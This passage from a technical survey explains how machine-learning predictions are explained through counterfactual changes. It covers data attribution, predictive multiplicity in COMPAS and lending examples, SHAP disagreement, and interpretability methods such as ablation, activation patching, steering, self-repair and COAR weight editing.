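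However, influential examples often resemble the input. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest datamodel weights tended to look like the test image, and they used this to find near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets. A list of similar images can therefore be a reasonable place to start looking for influential ones, but showing that they changed the output requires deleting them and retraining the model, or using an estimate that agrees with the results of doing so.

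Developers also use influence scores to decide what data to train on next. In imitation learning, where a model learns from demonstrations, *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how giving each demonstration more or less weight would affect performance on the target task. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that most influenced a model in past training are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, since the model may have little left to learn from them.

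## Training a different type of model

The applicant earning 35 could ask whether a decision tree would have approved the loan. A decision tree sorts applicants by applying yes/no tests to their features. If the lender allows one test, the tree that best fits the five records checks whether income exceeds 36.5, and it refuses the applicant. If the lender allows no tests, the tree must predict the most common outcome for everybody. Three of the five borrowers repaid, so it approves the applicant. Both trees are fitted to the same data, so the applicant's question has no single answer until somebody limits the tree's size.

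### What else has to stay the same

A new type of model usually needs new settings. A developer who switched from a neural network to a decision tree, which has no learning rate, would have to tune the tree from the beginning. Other settings matter even when a question is about changing only one, because the measured effect of an optimizer can depend on which combinations of the other settings a researcher averages over.

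The tree with no questions is wrong about two of the five past borrowers, so its approval is a poor reason to think the lender should have approved this applicant. Only a comparison of models with similar accuracy can show whether the lender could have approved the applicant without predicting worse overall. But accuracy has to be allowed to change if the question is what would have happened if the lender had bought a cheaper type of model.

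The random seed is harder to hold fixed than the notation $A(D, H', s)$ suggests. Two networks of different sizes need different numbers of starting weights, so using the same seed for both doesn't give them the same start. Because of retraining noise, the answer is usually a distribution:

$$p_H(x) = P_s\big(A(D, H, s)(x) = 1\big),$$

the share of retrained models of type $H$ that approve $x$. Suppose 90% of networks of one type would approve an applicant, and 30% of another type. Someone who trained a single network of each type would see no difference about a third of the time.

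### Equally good models with conflicting predictions

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as every model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

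$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f) \leq \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \}.$$

The lender's model and the version with three voters both classify all five past borrowers correctly. If we compare models by training error, the two belong to the same Rashomon set even with $\epsilon = 0$, but they classify the applicant earning 35 differently.

This kind of conflict is called predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one good model disagrees with the deployed model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developers replaced the deployed model with one other good model. With $h_0$ for the deployed model and $n$ people,

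$$\alpha_\epsilon = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \delta_\epsilon = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Suppose there are ten applicants and two other good models. Model A's decisions differ from the deployed model's for applicants 1 and 2, and model B's differ for applicants 2, 3 and 4. At least one of the two models would change the decision for four applicants, so the ambiguity is 4/10. Switching to B would change the most decisions, three, so the discrepancy is 3/10.

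The tolerance $\epsilon$ determines which models count as equally good. Suppose the deployed model is wrong about applicants 2 and 9. Model A also makes two mistakes, on applicants 1 and 9, while model B makes three, on 3, 4 and 9. Both models qualify with $\epsilon = 0.1$, but only A qualifies with $\epsilon = 0$, and ambiguity and discrepancy then both fall to 2/10. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that ambiguity and discrepancy also vary considerably depending on whether "equally good" refers to loss, to how well the model ranks people by risk, or to how well its probabilities match actual frequencies.

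Accuracy limits how much good models can disagree. When two models give different yes/no predictions, exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreements can't outnumber the two models' mistakes added together. If $R(h_0)$ is the deployed model's error rate, then

$$\delta_\epsilon \leq 2R(h_0) + \epsilon.$$

For the ten applicants with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 5/10.

### How many people are affected

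Marx and colleagues calculated both measures exactly for linear classifiers that predict whether defendants or released prisoners will be arrested again or miss a court date. To calculate ambiguity, they searched, for each person, for the most accurate classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction. If its error rate was within the tolerance, the person counted as affected. To calculate discrepancy, they searched for the classifier within the tolerance that agreed least often with the original.

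Across eight datasets, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions from classifiers within one percentage point of the best error rate. One dataset came from an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. On that dataset, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. The best classifier was wrong about a third of the time, so others could be nearly as accurate while disagreeing with it about many people. In another COMPAS dataset, on violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

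For comparison, they trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the first COMPAS dataset. Among these, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy was 7%. A developer who trains a batch of ordinary models can therefore detect multiplicity but can't rule it out. But the exact search may find classifiers that no developer would have produced, so 44% is better read as an upper limit on the share of people the choice of a linear model could affect.

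Ordinary models can also disagree often. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression with default settings on 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%, but all five gave the same prediction for only 68% of test cases on average. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds that models with statistically indistinguishable performance can give the same patient different predictions, and that higher-capacity models reduce the problem by being more accurate, as one would expect from the bound.

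The number of good models does not reliably indicate how much their predictions differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that the models in a large Rashomon set can make nearly uniform predictions, while those in a small set can make very diverse ones.

Language models show the same pattern after fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports significant variability in individual predictions across seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. Its illustrative example is two versions of a model that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of cases. On a yes/no task, this is the lowest agreement possible, because two models that are each wrong on 40% of cases can disagree on at most 80%.

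A single language model can also give conflicting answers. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies how one fixed model's decisions vary with random noise, the order of the answer options, or a rewording that preserves the meaning. A researcher should therefore ask the original model the same question several times before attributing a changed decision to the change of model.

### How much any good model needs a feature

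Feature scores describe one model, but Fisher and colleagues ask how much any good model could depend on a feature. They measure one model's reliance on a feature by swapping its values between random people and comparing the loss:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss after swapping}}{\text{expected loss before swapping}}.$$

A value of 1 means the feature makes no difference to accuracy, and a value of 2 means scrambling it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest $MR$ in the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature, and if the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much.

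If the two features that are always equal match the outcome 90% of the time, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ both have an error rate of 0.1. Scrambling $x_1$ raises the first model's error to 0.5 and leaves the second's unchanged. Model class reliance on $x_1$ therefore ranges from 1 to 5, which means a good model can ignore $x_1$ or use it heavily.

Swapping values between random people is like drawing them independently, so it can create impossible inputs. Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version that swaps $x_1$ only between people with the same $x_2$. In this example the swap changes nothing, so the range shrinks to the single value 1. This result correctly indicates that $x_1$ adds no information beyond $x_2$, but it does not show that some good models use $x_1$.

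They applied the method to COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. Using public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they trained flexible models to predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending and allowed a loss up to about 10% higher than that of the best fit.

| Features swapped | Reliance of the reference model | Range across good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
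| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

So scrambling race and sex raises the squared error of any good model in the class by at most 56%. Retraining without race and sex could not have established this limit, because it shows only that a good model can be built without them, and another good model may still use them.

The conclusion extends to COMPAS only if the class contains a good model that relies on these features, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. Nobody can check this assumption without access to the COMPAS formula. The division of features is also debatable, since differences in policing can make prior offences a proxy for race. The calculation is feasible only for certain model classes, and Fisher and colleagues had no general method for neural networks.

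### Thirty thousand small networks

Training networks with many combinations of settings takes a lot of computation, but researchers can reuse existing collections of trained models. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues use 30,000 small convolutional networks for each of four image datasets, all from one such collection. They measure the effect of a setting as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug. The collection's creators chose the settings independently at random, including the optimizer, learning rate, activation function and distribution of starting weights. A systematic difference between networks with different optimizers is therefore unlikely to come from their other settings.

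For each image, Karimi and colleagues measured how much a change of setting altered the prediction and how much it altered the saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image mattered. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from a network's later layers. They reasoned that if a map explains the prediction, settings that change the prediction a lot should also change the map a lot. As an ideal case, they used an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, for which the two effects correlate perfectly.

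They sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy and compared networks only within a group. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was higher among more accurate networks, but it remained moderate. They then shuffled the predictions between networks and recomputed the maps. Shuffling disrupts the influence that a setting has on the map through the prediction, so the drop in correlation roughly indicates the size of that influence. The gap between the real methods and the ideal case was widest among the most accurate networks. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the settings' influence on the maps did not pass through the prediction.

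Karimi and colleagues find this worrying because developers are more likely to deploy accurate models. But their ideal case seems too strict. A saliency map depends on how the network responds to changes in the image, and two networks can give an image the same label while responding to different pixels, in which case their maps should differ. Accurate networks also make similar predictions, so there is less variation in the predictions for the maps to reflect. The result shows that the maps depend on something besides the prediction, but that something could be a real property of each network.

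All the networks had the same random seed and the same architecture, with three layers and 4,970 parameters, so the study provides evidence about settings but not about architecture. On one dataset, CIFAR-10, even the top 1% of networks reached only 50–57% accuracy, which is weak by ordinary standards.

Karimi and colleagues also tested their proposed second model, which infers a network's prediction from the image and the settings. They trained it on a tenth of the networks, and it was right about 45% of the time on the rest. When they used only the most accurate 15% of networks, it was right about 80% of the time, probably because good networks agree more.

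### Comparing learning algorithms through their training data

Comparing predictions shows where two types of model differ, but often not why. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) look for features that models trained with one learning algorithm use and models trained with another do not. They compare distributions of retrained models, so a difference is less likely to be due to the random seed of a single training run.

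The method first fits datamodels for each algorithm, which give every test image a list of weights, one for each training image. Because the training images are the same, these lists can be compared entry by entry, even when the two networks have different architectures and no matching internal parts.

Shah and colleagues treat each list of weights as a vector, scale it to length 1, and subtract the part of the first algorithm's vector that points in the same direction as the second's. For instance, if the weights on two training images are (0.8, 0.6) for the first algorithm and (1, 0) for the second, the remainder is (0, 0.6), so the second training image matters only to the first algorithm. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the main patterns in these remainders across all test images. People look at the test images that best fit each pattern, guess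 what they have in common, and add that feature to other images to see whether the two sets of models react differently.

In one case, the researchers compared networks trained with and without data augmentation, which adds flipped and cropped copies of images to the training data. The method picked out spiders on webs and salamanders with yellow spots. Adding yellow dots to images raised the average confidence in "salamander" by 14% in networks trained with augmentation and 2% in those trained without it.

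Another experiment compared bird classifiers trained from scratch with ones pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the two groups relied on different misleading cues. Adding a yellow patch to an image raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% for the networks trained from scratch but lowered it for the pretrained ones. Adding a human face raised that confidence by up to 4% for the pretrained networks and had no significant effect on the others.

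These tests are convincing because they change the images and measure the result, instead of relying on someone's interpretation of a pattern. But they do not hold accuracy fixed. The pretrained bird classifiers were 89% accurate and the others 64%, so the comparison does not show how two equally accurate models would differ. All the case studies compared models with the same architecture but different training procedures, although the method would also work for different architectures.

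When Shah and colleagues analyzed only the images on which both algorithms made the same prediction, they found similar patterns. Two types of model can therefore reach the same prediction using different features.

### When good models have different explanations

Thackshanaramana measured how often this affects explanations by comparing SHAP feature rankings between each pair of models on the test cases where all five models agreed. Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both one tree-based model and the logistic regression rated high-risk, the main factor by SHAP was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the logistic regression.

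A smaller experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. The table supports this for linear and tree-based models, but two neural networks agree barely more with each other than with other types of model. In a further test, the explanations were identical for tree-based models trained with different seeds. This is only weak evidence that retraining noise doesn't cause the disagreement, because the software, XGBoost, makes essentially no random choices under its default settings.

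The main study also used a different SHAP algorithm for each model type, an exact one for trees and a sampling one for logistic regression, so part of the gap might come from the algorithms. Using LIME for both types on five datasets gave a gap of 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the reduction to LIME's linear approximations. Sarpong and Commey argue that a comparison of explanation methods is informative only if the methods compute the same quantity, and the same applies to a comparison of model types.

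In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate disagreement caused by retraining from disagreement caused by SHAP's sampling. They retrained models with different seeds while keeping SHAP's settings fixed, then kept a model fixed and reran SHAP with different samples of 100 people to supply values for the removed features. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, and rerunning SHAP caused more on datasets with about 45,000. In one credit dataset, two SHAP runs on the same neural network gave different top features in 43% of comparisons.

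If an explanation method gives different results across runs on one fixed model, the method is at fault, or at least too few samples were used. If the explanations of two models still differ when calculated exactly, the difference may be correct. For example, the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ make identical predictions when the two features are always equal, but they would respond differently if someone changed only $x_1$. An explanation method that gave both models the same scores under independent draws would be wrong about at least one of them.

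When good models rely on different features, one model's explanation cannot be used as a finding about the world. If one good model's predictions depend mainly on prior convictions and another's on age, for example, neither explanation shows which matters more for reoffending. Breiman made the same objection to drawing conclusions from a single well-fitting model.

### A person refused by one of many good models

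The lender can truthfully tell the applicant earning 35 that its model would have approved an income above 36.5. That explains the refusal but doesn't justify using this model instead of the one with three voters. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that a bank has a harder time justifying its lending model if an equally accurate one would have approved the applicant.

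Marx and colleagues argue that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. They suggest that developers consider giving these people the favourable prediction, or not deploying the model. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) discusses how multiplicity could also strengthen the enforcement of civil rights law, since developers can search for an equally accurate model that treats groups more fairly.

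However, one dissenting model is a weak reason to reverse a decision. Marx and colleagues found such a model for a COMPAS defendant by searching for it, and it gave almost everybody else the same prediction as before. It would be more informative to know what share of good models dissent. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a related measure, self-consistency, which is how stable a person's prediction is across models trained by the same procedure on different samples of the data. If a share $p$ of models approves an applicant, two randomly chosen models agree with probability

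$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This is 98% with $p = 0.01$ and 52% with $p = 0.4$. Both applicants count equally towards ambiguity, but only the second applicant's refusal is close to a 50–50 outcome.

Developers can also try to remove the conflicts between models. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose correcting training labels that no good model can predict, fixing biases in the region around a person, and adjusting pairs of models where they disagree. Developers can then train a single interpretable model on the reconciled predictions.

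More consistent predictions are not always better for the applicant. Besides arbitrariness, *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) raises the concern that a person might get the same outcome from every decision-maker. If all lenders used the model that refuses the applicant earning 35, none of them would approve the loan, whereas a lender using three voters would.

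## Changing a mechanism inside the model

To study how a model reaches its decisions, researchers keep the input, training data and model type the same and change a value that the trained model computes on the way to its output. In the lender's model, that value was the retrieved record. Comparing two lenders' decisions doesn't show how either model reaches them.

Choosing what to change is harder in a neural network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the parameters have no obvious meaning. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a component, such as a single neuron, an image filter or a whole layer.

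The network is then a graph in which each component computes a value and passes it to later ones. Most of the experiments below use transformers, the architecture behind language models. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. At the end, the model turns the last token's stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

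A circuit is a part of this graph that produces a particular behaviour. A mechanism can also be described in other ways. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions 1990s work that sorted a recurrent network's internal values into a few states and described the network as a machine moving between them.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and, like feature removal, needs a rule for what replaces it. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every input and the network adds this to its result. Zero ablation replaces the 10 with 0, so every result falls by 10. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output, which is also 10, so the results don't change. Mean ablation therefore measures only the part of a component's contribution that varies between inputs, whereas zero ablation also includes the constant part.

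Now suppose the component outputs 8 on half the inputs and 12 on the other half. For an input where it outputs 12, the common rules give these answers:

| Removal rule | Replacement | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −12 |
| Mean ablation | 10 | −2 |
| Resample ablation (the value from a random input) | 8 or 12 | −4 or 0 |

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a constant. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) adds that ablation doesn't really remove anything, because later components still receive a value, though it may be one they would never normally receive.

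Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, so an ablation that shrinks the stream magnifies everything that remains. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how often this happened when they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. The stream shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it.

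### Activation patching and indirect effects

Activation patching uses a value from another input, chosen so that the two inputs differ in one relevant way. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original input $x$.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the altered input $x'$. The researchers save its internal values.
3. In the patched run, it processes $x$ again, but with one internal value copied from the corrupted run.

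With the lender's model, the clean run could be an applicant earning 35, for whom the model retrieves the record at 33 and refuses. For an applicant earning 45, it retrieves the record at 48 and approves. If we run the first applicant again but replace the retrieved record with the one at 48, the model approves.

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, gives this comparison a name. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the input is the cause, the output is the effect and the component is a mediator between them. Let $m(x')$ be the value of component $m$ on $x'$. Then

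$$\text{total effect} = f(x') - f(x),$$
$$\text{indirect effect through } m = f_{m \leftarrow m(x')}(x) - f(x),$$
$$\text{direct effect} = f_{m \leftarrow m(x)}(x') - f(x).$$

For the two applicants, the total and indirect effects are both 1. The direct effect is 0, because income affects the decision only through the retrieved record.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by copying a clean value into the corrupted run, and the results may differ. Suppose either of two heads is enough to supply the right answer. Corrupting one head in the clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the whole answer back. If the network needs both heads, corrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring one doesn't bring it back.

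The same analysis can divide the effect of ablating a component. McGrath and colleagues separate the component's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later components. Suppose a head adds 10 to the logit of the correct token, and a later component subtracts 70% of what the head adds, leaving 3. Ablating the head to zero lowers the logit from 3 to 0, a total effect of −3. If we ablate the head but hold the later component at −7, the logit falls from 3 to −7, a direct effect of −10. If we keep the head at 10 but set the later component to 0, its value after the ablation, the logit rises from 3 to 10, an indirect effect of +7. A researcher who measured only the total effect would greatly underestimate what the head adds.

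### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a chosen amount of a vector to an internal activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts a model refuses and prompts it answers. The number $\alpha$ sets how far to push the activations along $v$. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which steering made a model refuse requests. They also cite cases where a direction predicted a behaviour accurately, but pushing along it didn't reliably change the behaviour.

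Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablation, patching and steering on one scale. They gave four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false. The models had to say which was which. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its opposite, then setting the neuron to $b$ is a dose of

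$$\lambda(b) = \frac{2b - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value for the opposite statement.

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Zero ablation is then a dose of −5 for the true statement, far beyond the value for the false one, and a dose of +5 for the false statement, which strengthens the signal already there. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but if $a$ and $a'$ are nearly equal, even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint is a large dose. An experimenter who uses either rule therefore unintentionally applies a different dose to every pair.

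In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons with a large effect on the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take for the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. Later neurons responded roughly in proportion to the dose between −1 and 1, but their response levelled off below −1. A large dose can therefore misrepresent how the model behaves in its normal range.

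### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used ablation and patching to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived at the office, John handed a book to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names, remove the one that appears twice and give the one that is left.

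They measured the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (The result depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.)

The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces an attention head's value only along chosen routes through the network. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated.

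Wang and colleagues started with the heads that affect the logits directly. Three of these, the name movers, mostly attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers simulated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

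Next they looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. They found four heads that reduce attention to the repeated name, which they called S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). These depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition and mostly pass along where the repeated name first appeared, rather than which name it is. Patching the earlier heads with values from sentences with altered position information produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect.

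The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, Wang and colleagues ablated every other head and left the MLP layers intact. They used mean ablation, averaging over the sentences with three names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, because every original sentence repeated one. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

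However, a simpler circuit without the two negative heads and some backup heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference instead of 0.46. Matching the output was therefore not enough to show that a circuit was complete. In a stricter test, the researchers ablated the same heads in the circuit and in the full model. The two gave similar results for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when the researchers searched for the sets that caused the largest disagreement, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit must be missing something important.

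Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating Mary as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of cases where the model ranked John above Mary from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because the prediction was about new inputs, although they admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

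*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the same task to show how patching can mislead when it replaces only one direction within an activation. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a network computes three values from an input $x$:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output, $2h_2 + h_3$, equals $x$ because $h_3 = x$ and $h_2$ is always zero. The value of $h_1$ does not affect the output. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch the sum $h_1 + h_2$ with its value on $x' = 5$. The sum rises by 4, and a patch along this direction splits the increase equally between $h_1$ and $h_2$, so $h_2$ becomes 2. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for $x'$. The patch produces this output only by activating a pathway that the network never normally uses, even though the result seems to identify the mechanism.

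*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises a reply from researchers whose method had been criticised. They argued that their explanations still predict what an intervention will do and let people control the model. That is a good defence if the goal is to change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model computes its answer when nobody intervenes.

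### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name to the output. The researchers chose the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the ablation and found a drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. They set the heads' outputs to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may account for some of the difference. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

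Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 prompts about facts. After an ablation, later attention layers often contributed more, and the MLP layers that normally lower the score (logit) of the most likely token lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

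Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 to a logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. In some cases it was so large that ablating the head improved the prediction.

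They estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from the division by the stream's size. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss even if no other component responds.

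Some components always oppose others, which can also look like repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of whatever the model is about to predict. If the name movers stop promoting Mary, this head suppresses Mary less. The paper measures each head's share of the repair by dividing the rise in that head's contribution by the total rise among all later components.

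Ahmad and colleagues think this explains self-repair more generally. In the earlier example, the component that subtracts 70% of a head's output does so whether or not anyone ablates the head. It doesn't need to detect the damage. They tested this idea by changing the dose to the neurons behind the true/false verdict and measuring the contribution $E$ of each later component $r$:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

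If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. A straight line with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component always opposes the earlier signal. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

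The experiment supports constant opposition as a major cause of self-repair, but three of the ten heads did not follow the rule. For the true/false task, Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights were linked to words about truth, so the figure of 52 out of 68 doesn't measure how common opposition is in general. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results may be compatible, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as an ablation does.

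Gong and colleagues instead look for backups by measuring the effect of ablating each head twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads. They rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing three other heads instead of the name movers caused similar damage but gave a score of only 0.40, so the backups seem to respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. In eight other models, adding the heads this method found made circuits more complete than adding random heads did.

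Gong and colleagues also prove that researchers who use only activations, gradients and single ablations from the intact model may be unable to tell a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They may still be able to identify the backup from the weights. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, components whose input weights aligned more closely with the main neurons' outputs tended to have larger slopes (a rank correlation of 0.73).

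### Random ablations and weight editing

Ablating many components at once can reveal some of the redundancy that single ablations miss. COAR, the method that Shah and colleagues propose, works much like datamodels, with components in place of training examples. It ablates a random set of components, records the output for one input and repeats this many times. It then fits a score $w_i$ for each component, so that after ablating a set $C'$,

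$$\text{output} \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i.$$

Unlike datamodels, COAR needs no retraining. Shah and colleagues ran ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, 100,000 times, each time with the weights of a random 5% of the filters set to zero. They then tested COAR's scores on new random sets of filters. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating one filter at a time. On a smaller classifier, the correlation was 0.74 when they ablated 10% of the filters, the same share used to fit the scores, and 0.68 when they ablated 15%.

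A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so a sum of separate effects is only a rough description of the network. COAR also estimates the effect of each filter in ResNet-50 while more than 1,100 others are missing, and the filter may matter less in the intact network.

Setting weights to zero is also a simple form of weight editing. Unlike a patch, which changes one run of the model, an edit applies to every future input. Editing therefore requires one set of examples whose outputs should change and another whose outputs should stay the same. Shah and colleagues compared COAR scores between these sets to choose which filters to remove.

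| Aim of the edit | Filters removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a photograph of a pen labelled "keyboard" | 3 | The model labels it correctly |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | Accuracy on the class falls from 66% to 20% |
| Improve the worst-served group in a set of bird photographs | 210 | Accuracy for the group rises from 64% to 83% |
| Improve the worst-served group in a set of celebrity photographs | 26 | Accuracy for the group rises from 47% to 85% |
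| Stop a planted blue square from triggering the label "airplane" | 25 | Accuracy on images with the square rises from 37% to 84% |

Most of these edits had little effect on other images, but the one for celebrity photographs lowered overall accuracy by 5%. The results show that small edits can change specific behaviours. They are weaker evidence that the removed filters contained those behaviours, since other edits might also have worked.

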